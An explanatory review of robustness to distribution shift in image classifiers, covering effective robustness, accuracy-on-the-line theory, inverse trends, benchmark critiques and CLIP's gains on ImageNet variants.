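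Adversarially trained networks did well by this measure, with an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense because adversarial training trains a network to give the same prediction when the pixels change slightly, and neighbouring frames differ slightly. But adversarial training also makes the network less accurate on ordinary images. Among the ResNet-50 versions, the average τ was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

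An invented example shows how both can be true. Of 100 clips, an ordinary network classifies the anchor frame correctly in 75 and stays correct through all the neighbouring frames in 55 of those. An adversarially trained network classifies 60 anchor frames correctly and stays correct in 48. It loses only 12 clips instead of 20, but it still has fewer clips correct throughout because it started with fewer correct anchor frames.

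There were exceptions on video. The EfficientNet-L2 in the table above combined high accuracy with a ρ of 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust. On the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust, training on some simple distortions helped by both measures. A ResNet-50 trained on heavily compressed JPEG images had a ρ of 5.4 and a τ of 6.3, and training on greyscale images gave a ρ of 6.9 and a τ of 1.8. YouTube's video compression might explain the JPEG result, but it wouldn't explain the greyscale one.

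### Does synthetic robustness predict natural robustness?

Taori and colleagues tested whether distorted images could stand in for new photographs by correlating the non-standard models' effective robustness on synthetic shifts with their effective robustness on natural ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that synthetic tests rank the models exactly as natural shifts do, and 0 would mean that they give no information about that ranking.

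| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to image corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The correlation on ImageNet-V2 may be weak partly because ρ varies so little between models. Nearly all of them have a ρ within about 1.5 points of zero, and some of that variation is noise. The correlation would probably be higher if the natural differences were larger or the test set bigger. Even so, synthetic tests are not a substitute for ImageNet-V2, because a method can make a large difference on distorted images and almost none on ImageNet-V2.

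Some individual distortions show stronger correlations, such as brightness changes, where robustness has a correlation of up to 0.56 with robustness on ImageNet-V2. But the ResNet-50 trained on images of altered brightness has a ρ of −0.3 on ImageNet-V2, so training on that distortion isn't what makes a model robust. Robustness to adversarial attacks has a correlation of up to 0.84 with consistency between video frames, which fits the results for adversarially trained networks.

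Failing to control for accuracy can make a weak correlation look strong. Gu and colleagues had earlier found that robustness on video correlated almost perfectly with accuracy under colour distortions (correlations near 0.95). Accurate models do well on both, which would by itself create such a correlation. When Taori and colleagues controlled for accuracy, they found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5, though they also used more carefully cleaned videos. One of their examples is a network trained on images with altered colour saturation. Its accuracy falls by 1 point when the saturation is changed, compared with 12 points for an ordinary network, but on video it falls by 18 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary network.

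### The exceptions on ImageNet-R

Robustness methods help mainly on renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced one such method, DeepAugment, which passes each training image through a network built for another purpose, such as compressing or enlarging pictures, while randomly changing that network's internal values. This produces a distorted but recognisable copy, and the classifier trains on both the copies and the originals. Combined with AugMix, DeepAugment cut ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R by almost 11 points, the result that Hendrycks and colleagues cited against Taori and colleagues.

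Accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes didn't rise, so general improvement can't explain this gain. Taori and colleagues added the model to their collection and found an effective robustness (ρ) of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, −0.1 on ImageNet-V2 and none on ObjectNet.

A network that combined adversarial training with layers that remove noise from its internal features also did well on renditions, with a ρ of 22.7 and a τ of 5.7. Adversarial training can therefore be worthwhile on this shift, although the plainer version at the start of this section wasn't. The highest value was 29.1, for a model trained on extra data, which may have included renditions. Among models without adversarial training or extra data, robustness to corruptions has a correlation of 0.76 with robustness on ImageNet-R.

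Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these results refute the idea that robustness methods cannot help with natural shifts. They also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped against artificial blur and similar distortions also helped on these. But on photographs of clothing that differed in size, viewpoint and how much was hidden, most improvements came with higher accuracy on the original kind of image. AugMix, for instance, raised the score by 2.2 points on the shifted photographs and by 2.8 on the original kind.

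Their case for larger networks is weaker because it relies on the raw drop in accuracy. ResNet-152 loses 51.9 points between photographs and renditions, about four fewer than ResNet-50, but it is also slightly more accurate on photographs (93.2% versus 92.1%). On the logit scale, its accuracy is 0.16 higher than ResNet-50's on photographs and 0.22 higher on renditions, so a baseline with a slope of about 1.4 would account for the whole gain on renditions. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' broader finding that changing the architecture adds little robustness beyond what accuracy predicts.

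### Do recent papers control for accuracy?

Taori and colleagues recommended in 2020 that robustness measures control for standard accuracy. Few papers on test-time adaptation seem to have followed this advice. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model, or just its predictions, using unlabelled test images as they arrive. Researchers now often apply it to CLIP and report results on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The comparisons below, from 2025 and 2026, give raw accuracy or drops in accuracy without subtracting a fitted baseline.

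In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 20 methods under the same conditions. They report ImageNet accuracy beside the scores on shifted datasets, so readers can at least see how much of a gain is general rather than specific to the shifted data. The methods include TPS, which learns a small correction to each class's text representation, and OnZeta, which uses the model's earlier predictions to estimate how common each class is.

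| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 66.7% | 60.9% | 47.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% |
| TPS | 70.3% | 64.0% | 58.4% | 79.3% | 50.3% |
| OnZeta | 71.1% | 63.3% | 48.6% | 75.5% | 52.1% |

On ImageNet-V2, TPS gains 3.2 points, slightly less than the 3.6 it gains on ImageNet, so it looks more accurate but not more robust. Huang and colleagues also report that TPS reduces the average drop from ImageNet to the four shifted sets from 9.5 to 7.3 points. About three quarters of that reduction comes from ImageNet-A. Among the ImageNet-trained models above the knee, each extra point on ImageNet went with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so even TPS's gain of 10.6 points there might only follow the usual trend. CLIP models learned from different data, however, and may follow a different trend. One could fit a baseline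 to unadapted CLIP models of several sizes and check whether the adapted ones lie above it.

*Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment*, a 2025 paper, reports ImageNet accuracy but summarises each method by its average raw score. For one method, the average over the four shifted sets rises from 40.7% to 47.7%, but ImageNet accuracy also rises, from 58.2% to 63.4%, so general improvement could account for much of the seven-point gain on the shifted sets.

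Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, leave ImageNet accuracy out of their main comparison on these sets. Their method scores up to 1.7 points higher than one rival and up to 10.2 points higher than another, BATCLIP, and they conclude that its benefits extend to natural shifts. Without ImageNet scores for the adapted models, we can't tell whether the method made CLIP more robust or just more accurate. The margins also depend on the set-up. Kim and colleagues report 39.9% for BATCLIP on ImageNet-Sketch, while Huang and colleagues measured 44.3% with the same size of CLIP model. That 4.4-point difference is larger than the method's advantage over the stronger rival.

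*Prompting without Panic* (Hebbalaguppe, Kandar and colleagues, 2025) uses these test sets to study calibration, meaning whether a model that is 90% confident is right 90% of the time. Adaptation can raise accuracy and still make a model overconfident, and neither ρ nor τ measures overconfidence.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of how vision transformers learn from one another, tries to control for accuracy, but it defines "effective robustness" as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, this ratio is 0.78 for AlexNet and 0.87 for PNASNet, although both lie close to the standard trend. The ratio therefore still favours accurate models, and its values can't be compared with ρ. The study also compares models at training checkpoints with the same ID accuracy, which avoids this bias without a fitted line.

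## Why do models fall on a line, and when do they not?

Effective robustness is a model's distance from the line on which ordinary models fall, so it is only meaningful when such a line exists, as it clearly does on ImageNet-V2. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely this pattern holds and gave it its usual name, "accuracy on the line". Across many models, out-of-distribution accuracy is close to a linear function of in-distribution accuracy on the probit scale. The pattern holds for satellite images as well as for new versions of ImageNet. It breaks down on tissue slides from a new hospital, and on some datasets the models that do best on the original data do worse on the shifted data.

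### How widely the line holds

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, tested each model on both, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The table gives the R² of each straight-line fit, where 1 is a perfect fit.

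| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another replication | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with pictures taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| YCB-Objects, computer-generated images for estimating an object's pose | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
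| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs (networks pretrained on ImageNet) | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam (networks trained from scratch) | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

FMoW and iWildCam belong to WILDS, a collection of datasets whose shifts come from practical applications. In FMoW, models classify what a satellite image shows. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted test images from 2016 to 2018. The OOD score is the model's accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. In iWildCam, models identify the animal species, if any, in camera-trap photographs from around the world. The shifted test photographs come from cameras that are absent from the training data and differ in angle, lighting and background.

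The paper lists all of these as precise trends, but that overstates the fit on iWildCam, where the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained for networks trained from scratch. Networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a separate line on iWildCam, but they fall on the same line as all the other models on FMoW and the CIFAR-10 replications.

Surprisingly, how a model is trained has little effect on whether it falls on the line. On CIFAR-10, the team varied network size, optimisation settings and the number of passes through the data, and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the images. Each change moved models along the line but not off it, with an R² of 0.99 every time. The same happened on FMoW, the computer-generated objects and the fog images. More data from the same source therefore raises OOD accuracy by about as much as the line predicts, which agrees with Taori and colleagues'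 experiments on subsets of ImageNet.

R² can make a fit look better than it is when the models cover a wide range of accuracy, so the error in percentage points is more informative. Miller and colleagues conjecture that on shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, every model given ordinary training on the original dataset alone will fall within one percentage point of the line. The standard networks in Taori and colleagues' collection roughly match this conjecture.

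### What older theory allowed

Theorists had already derived limits on how much accuracy can change between distributions. In their simplest form, they look like this:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here D and D′ are the original and shifted distributions, f is the model, and d is a distance between the distributions, such as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. AlexNet's accuracy is 12.5 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, so ignoring sampling error, d must be at least 0.125. The inequality then allows a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet to score anywhere from 67.5% to 92.5% on ImageNet-V2. Real networks with that ImageNet accuracy score within about a point of 68.6%.

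The inequality is correct, but it can make OOD accuracy predictable only by guaranteeing that OOD and ID accuracy are nearly equal. In the experiments, OOD accuracy is much lower than ID accuracy and still predictable. Explaining this requires an assumption about the models or the shift, and researchers have proposed two simple mathematical models based on such assumptions.

### Skill and difficulty

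Recht and colleagues suggested one explanation alongside ImageNet-V2. It assumes that every image has a difficulty τ, every classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty and rises towards 100% as skill increases further. The explanation also assumes that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

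The accuracy on the whole test set follows in two steps. Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is at most s − τ, or in other words that Z + τ is at most s. Z and τ are both normal, so their sum is normal too, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. This gives:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, which undoes Φ, accuracy is simply (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), a linear function of skill. Now take two test sets, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂². Solving the first equation for s and putting the result into the second gives:

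probit(new accuracy) = u · probit(original accuracy) + v

with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

Skill no longer appears in the equation, so every classifier lies on the same line. Suppose both variances are 1 and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average. Then u is 1 and v is −0.5/√2, or about −0.354. A model with 80% accuracy on the original set has a probit value of 0.842. Subtracting 0.354 leaves 0.488, which corresponds to 68.7% accuracy on the new set. For a model with 90% on the original set, the probit value falls from 1.282 to 0.928, which corresponds to 82.3%.

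These invented settings come remarkably close to the real results on ImageNet-V2.

| Model | ImageNet | Predicted on ImageNet-V2 | Measured on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.5% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors, from before deep learning | 35.1% | 23.1% | 24.1% |

A slope above 1 in percentage points, such as the 1.11 that Recht and colleagues measured, is no sign that better models have extra resistance to the shift. In the example above, all models face the same increase in difficulty, yet the model with 80% accuracy loses 11.3 points and the one with 90% loses only 7.7. Better models lose less because fewer of their images are close to the point where they start to fail.

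Recht and colleagues warn that their model is an illustration, not the true explanation. Its strongest assumption is that each image has one difficulty, which is the same for every classifier, so a more skilled classifier has a better chance on every image. Mania and Sra looked for conditions that produce a line and arrived at a similar assumption. According to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023), Mania and Sra's two conditions are that a model seldom gets an image right when a more accurate model gets it wrong, and that each image is about as likely to appear in the new data as in the old.

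The line also describes only the models that people train, not every possible program. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a good model with a random guesser produces a model that is off the line. If half the answers of the model that scores 80% on the original images and 68.7% on the new ones are replaced with random class names, its scores fall to about 40% and 34%. An ordinary model with 40% on the original images would score only 27% on the new ones, so the mixture has an effective robustness of about seven points, even though it is less useful than the original model. Its relative robustness is about −34 points, which shows that the change made the model worse on the new images.

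### Shifts in a random direction

Miller and colleagues' own mathematical model describes the shift in more detail. It has two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. An image is a list of d numbers, scattered around the point μ for one class and −μ for the other, with the same variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier sums the numbers with weights θ and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Its accuracy on the original data is Φ(θ·μ / (σ|θ|)), where θ·μ measures how well the weights line up with the true difference between the classes.

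The shift changes the centre of each class and the amount of scatter:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

The factor α shrinks or stretches the useful difference between the classes, γ changes the noise, and Δ is a random direction in which the centre moves by an amount β. Putting these into the accuracy formula gives:

probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · probit(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ / |θ|)

The last term is the only one that can push classifiers off a common line. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand, so θ·Δ/|θ| is tiny. The theorem makes this exact. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line with slope α/γ is at most

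(β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

which shrinks as d^(−1/2). With α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should score 81.5% OOD. In 100,000 dimensions, its score will be within about 0.1 points of that figure with 95% probability. In 100 dimensions, the margin is several points.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers and two classes, though in the team's simulations nearest-neighbour classifiers and other nonlinear methods followed the same line. It also can't fully reproduce the ImageNet-V2 results, because its line has no offset. A classifier with 50% accuracy stays at 50%, whereas the skill-and-difficulty model allows for images that are harder overall.

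Its key condition is that the shift direction Δ is independent of the weights θ. An adversary who looks at the model before choosing the shift violates this condition, which is why adversarial attacks don't produce a line. Pretraining on other data can also violate it if those data contain information about the shift, and the model may then lie above the line. Miller and colleagues saw such an effect when they tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 images without training them on CIFAR-10. These networks followed a different line, with a smaller drop in accuracy from the old test set to the new one. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the original data, and part from the new images being harder for current methods.

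A spurious feature can also break the condition, even without an adversary. If training gives a large weight to grassy backgrounds and the backgrounds then change, the shift runs along a direction the classifier depends on, rather than a random one. The classifiers that depend on it most will lose the most accuracy.

### Noise that breaks the line

The theorem also assumes that the scatter is the same in every direction. Real images vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and little in others, such as fine detail. Isotropic noise, which is added independently to every pixel, raises the variance by the same amount in every direction, so it has the most effect where the images vary least. A classifier that relies on fine detail then loses more accuracy than one with the same ID accuracy that relies on broad patches of colour. If the noise has the same pattern of variation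 as the images, it raises the variance by the same factor in every direction, and linear classifiers with the same ID accuracy lose the same amount.

Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. The line had an R² of only 0.44 with isotropic noise, but 0.93 with noise that matched the covariance of the images (how their pixel values vary together). This is good evidence that the shape of the noise matters, at least for this synthetic shift. It isn't enough to predict whether a new collection of photographs will produce a line, and the paper doesn't explain why the same kinds of distortion give straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

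### Tissue slides from a new hospital

Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, has a natural shift, but models do not fall on a line. Its images show small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients, and the classifier predicts whether a patch contains tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data, where slides are stained and imaged differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals in the training data, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

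The spread persisted after the researchers averaged ten runs of each model, so unlucky training runs don't fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't make the relation tighter. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the spread but didn't remove it.

Another possible cause is that patches from the same slide look alike, so thousands of them may carry no more information than a much smaller test set. When the team imitated this by filling a CIFAR-10 test set with altered copies of a few images, OOD accuracy became much more variable. Doing the same to the training set had a far smaller effect. These results make the explanation plausible for Camelyon17 but don't prove it. Camelyon17 has no usable trend to subtract, so effective robustness has no clear meaning there.

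### Inverse trends

Teney and colleagues found a downward trend inside the Camelyon17 scatter. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random starting points, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all ten networks, more passes led to slightly higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lower accuracy on the new one.

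These ordinary models differ so little in ID accuracy that the trend is sometimes visible only in a close-up of the plot. To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same features. In several of the resulting plots, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy up to a point and then falls.

Teney and colleagues show how earlier studies mostly missed such patterns. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the ordinary models retrained for ten passes, they got the same vertical band as Wenzel and colleagues, whose earlier study had reported no trade-off on any dataset. The networks differ in overall OOD accuracy, which hides the decline within each one. Researchers who keep only the models with the best ID accuracy can also miss a trade-off, because they discard the models that would reveal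 it.

They found inverse trends on four of five further datasets. One consists of research paper abstracts, which a language model sorts into 172 subject categories, and its test abstracts come from a different period than its training abstracts. Another is Waterbirds, a set of artificial composite images whose test images reverse the usual pairing of bird and background in the training images.

An inverse trend within one network is a narrow finding. It concerns choices such as when to stop training, and a rising trend can still hold across networks of very different quality. Teney and colleagues say they can't estimate how common inverse trends are. They expect a rising line under mild shifts, no clear trend or a falling one as more features become misleading, and uniformly low accuracy under the most severe shifts. They put ImageNet-V2 at the mild end, where improving ID accuracy is enough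 to improve OOD accuracy.

### How label noise can reverse the slope

In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues describe one way a rising line can turn into a falling one. It requires wrong labels in the training data and many nuisance features, which are image details irrelevant to the class.

Suppose a training photograph of a lake is labelled "airport". Knowing what lakes and airports look like doesn't help a network predict this label, so if training continues until the network fits every label, it has to memorise the example by giving weight to irrelevant details, such as the exact pattern of ripples. With more wrong labels, the network gives weight to more of these details. On new images from the original source, the details vary at random and their effects largely cancel out, so accuracy hardly suffers. But if a distribution shift moves many of them in the same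 direction, their effects can add up and lower accuracy.

If a linear classifier gives a weight of 0.02 to each of 100 irrelevant features, and a shift moves each feature by 0.5 against the correct answer, the classifier's score for that answer falls by 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1. Any image that it had classified correctly by a margin of less than 1 is now misclassified. Sanyal and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier's chance of error grows with the number of irrelevant features it uses, provided that their weights aren't negligible, the shift tends to work against them, and many images have small margins.

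More training data does not always improve OOD accuracy. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, adding data always raised ID accuracy, but it lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong. This happened because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise.

To test the idea on real images, the team trained more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW with an added correlation between an image's region and its label. The trend was downward when the label noise probability was 0.5 and the networks fitted every training label. It was upward with clean labels, and more weakly upward when the labels were noisy but the networks hadn't memorised them all, for example because training had stopped early.

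These experiments isolate the cause well, but that noise rate is extreme for a curated dataset. Label noise alone also didn't reverse the slope in these datasets; the added correlation was necessary too. The experiments therefore show that this mechanism can reverse the slope, but not how often it does so in ordinary training.

### Can a benchmark with a strong line detect spurious features?

Domain generalization methods are meant to help models do better on data from new sources by making them ignore spurious features. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared such methods on seven datasets under equal conditions and found that ordinary training, carefully done, did as well as the best of them. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues attribute this result to the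 benchmarks rather than to spurious features doing little harm in practice.

Stanford HAI's article about their work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, describes a classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand. Suppose 95% of the training animals stand on their usual background, and we compare two models. Model A uses only the animal and is right 85% of the time on any background. Model B also uses the background, and is right 95% of the time when the background is the usual one and 55% of the time when it isn't.

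| Share of animals on their usual background | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 85% | 93% |
| 90% | 85% | 91% |
| 75% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 85% | 75% |
| 5% | 85% | 57% |

A test set where 90% of images have the usual background is shifted, and Model B loses accuracy on it. But Model B still scores higher than Model A, so higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy. A researcher who had invented a method for producing Model A would see it score lower on both test sets and give up the method. Ignoring the background improves a model's score on the benchmark only when the share falls below 75%. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), an earlier workshop paper, states the general condition that the misleading correlation has to reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

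Salaudeen and colleagues argue that when this condition holds, a strong positive line should not appear. Most popular benchmarks have such a line, so by this reasoning they can't show whether a method has reduced a model's reliance on spurious features. But the absence of a line isn't enough to make a benchmark a good test, because isotropic noise destroys the line on CIFAR-10 without any misleading background.

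A linear trend is no criticism of ImageNet-V2, since Recht and colleagues built it to resemble ImageNet and not to break any correlation. The trend is more awkward for ObjectNet, which was built to break the link between objects and their backgrounds. Ordinary ImageNet models still fall close to a rising line on it, with an r² of 0.95. These models may all depend on backgrounds to a similar degree. If so, ObjectNet lowers their scores together, and they stay on a line well below the one that marks equal accuracy on both datasets. Dependence on background could then cause a large part of the drop while explaining almost none of the ranking. A model's place in the ObjectNet ranking is therefore weak evidence of how much it uses the background compared with other models.

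### Subsets where the trend reverses

Even if a benchmark has a rising line overall, it may contain many images on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a search method called OODSelect to find them. For each dataset, it works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the original data, and record which of them classify each shifted image correctly.
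2. Fix the size of the subset, and give every shifted image a weight between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent until the models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the selected images are as negatively correlated as possible.
4. Check the correlation on other models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Shifted test examples | Largest subset with a reversed trend | Share |
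|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, online comments about various groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one of two held-out hospitals | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from another dataset | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife photographs from another camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

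On the chest X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all images and −0.60 over the selected 55,000. In Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 over the full set and −0.77 over a selected subset of up to 1,000 images. The selected bobcat pictures tended to show the animal partly hidden or in infrared, while the rest more often showed it centred and in daylight.

The trend can fall on 77% of the images and still rise overall. Out of every 100 X-rays, a better model might get two fewer right among the 77 and eight more right among the other 23, for a net gain of six. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far, so a correlation of −0.60 could go with a serious loss for the patients concerned or a slight one. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, MIT EECS reports that some of the best models at one hospital were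 the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, which is a stronger claim than the correlation alone supports.

Tests by Salaudeen and colleagues show that models with higher accuracy on the original data do worse on the selected images, and that this reversal isn't just a product of searching through many images. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the search wasn't just finding hard pictures. The reversal also appeared in models that weren't used in the search, and on the X-rays it persisted, though more weakly, when the test models came from entirely different families of networks.

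The cause is less certain. The selected X-rays had almost the same share of healthy patients as the full set (39% against 38%), which rules out a simple change in class frequencies. They contained more cases in one category of pleural disease, which affects the lining of the lungs. But a second hospital that labels borderline cases differently could also produce a reversed trend, because a model that had learned the first hospital's labelling habits more thoroughly would agree less with the second hospital's labels. The researchers also asked AI models to describe what the selected photographs had in common, but the descriptions were inconsistent. Without a description, a hospital can't recognise the affected patients in advance.

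The lines in this study were also much looser than the one on ImageNet-V2. A correlation of 0.86 corresponds to an R² of 0.74, and Salaudeen and colleagues count anything above 0.3 as accuracy on the line. They didn't search ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet for reversed subsets, so the size of any there is unknown. In the preprint's abstract, they write that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of combining different kinds of images, but in the abstract published at the NeurIPS conference, they write that it "can be". The milder wording fits the evidence better, because one dataset had a reversed subset of only 6%.

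### The line as evidence about common shifts

Defenders of these benchmarks can reasonably reply that the satellite images of 2016 to 2018 and the new camera sites show what happens when time passes or somebody installs another camera, and that nobody selected them to preserve misleading correlations. Ordinary models stayed close to a rising line on them, which is evidence that such shifts seldom reverse the cues on which models rely. If cows in the new photographs still mostly stand on grass, a classifier that uses grass as a clue will do better on them, and a benchmark that scores it lower would misrepresent those photographs. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge a similar view, under which a correlation that still holds in the combined data isn't spurious.

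They answer that a cue can help on average and still harm the people or animals for whom it fails, such as the cow on a beach. That is true of Model B in the example, which is wrong 45% of the time on unusual backgrounds even when it has the best overall score. This is a reason to report results on subsets as well as the average, but it doesn't make the average wrong.

Miller and colleagues are more cautious about their result than some who use it. They say that not all shifts produce a line and that researchers should not work on ID accuracy alone. When a line appears, they consider it reasonable to expect one under similar shifts. On CIFAR-10, for instance, a line appeared for two replications and for two test sets from other sources. There is less reason to expect one for a new hospital or a new kind of camera, where the only way to find out is to test several models on labelled images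 from the new source.

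## Did training on web-scale data make models robust?

Almost every network in the 2020 comparisons was trained on ImageNet, and none scored far above the trend line on ImageNet-V2. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images and released in 2021, scored far above it. It also recognised far more sketches, renditions and oddly placed objects than an ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy. Later experiments traced the gain to the training images rather than the captions. Training on web photographs is enough to produce CLIP's advantage on new photographs, but most of its advantage on drawings comes from drawings in its training data.

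### How CLIP classifies images

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two lists measures how well a text fits an image. During training, CLIP receives an image and 32,768 snippets of text, and has to pick the snippet that accompanied the image on the web. It gives snippet cᵢ the probability

exp(s(x, cᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(x, cₖ)/τ)

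where s(x, c) is the similarity between image x and text c, and τ is a small number that controls how strongly CLIP favours the best match. Training raises the probability of the true snippet, which brings matching images and texts closer together and pushes the other pairs apart. Researchers call this a contrastive loss.

The same similarity score lets CLIP classify images into any list of classes. To test it on ImageNet, an evaluator writes a short text for each of the 1,000 classes, such as "a photo of a teapot", and takes the text most similar to the image as the model's answer. If the similarity is 0.30 for "teapot" and 0.25 for "coffeepot", and τ is 0.01, CLIP gives "teapot" e⁵, or about 150, times the probability of "coffeepot". This is called zero-shot classification, although CLIP's training data from the web included many teapots.

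### Same ImageNet accuracy, different scores elsewhere

CLIP's developers compared their best model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both score 76.2% on ImageNet, so any difference in their accuracy on a shifted test set is also a difference in effective robustness, and comparing them doesn't require a fitted baseline.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
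| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

On ImageNet-V2, CLIP loses 6.1 points of accuracy and the ResNet loses 11.9. Recht and colleagues' linear trend predicts about 64.4% accuracy for both, so CLIP's effective robustness is 5.7 points, more than twice the highest value among the earlier networks listed above.

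The largest difference in the table, on ImageNet-A, is the hardest to interpret. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that ResNet-50 networks misclassified, and a ResNet-101 makes many of the same mistakes. The differences on the other four sets don't have this problem.

The gain also seems limited to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that every CLIP model tested had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts, but that CLIP generally brought no improvement on the benchmark's other tests. On one natural shift set, ImageNet-V2, the CLIP models did not have higher raw accuracy than the standard models.

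### Did the older networks study for the test?

In its post announcing CLIP, OpenAI conjectures that ordinary classifiers "cheat" on benchmarks, like a student who has studied only past exam papers. Zero-shot CLIP can't do this because it hasn't trained on the benchmark's data.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" tested the conjecture by keeping CLIP's image network fixed and training a simple classifier on its output, using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, a gain that had previously taken the field roughly three years, but average accuracy on seven shifted test sets fell slightly.

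| Test set | Change after training a classifier on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | +5.8 |
| YTBB-Robust (video) | +0.6 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video) | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 |
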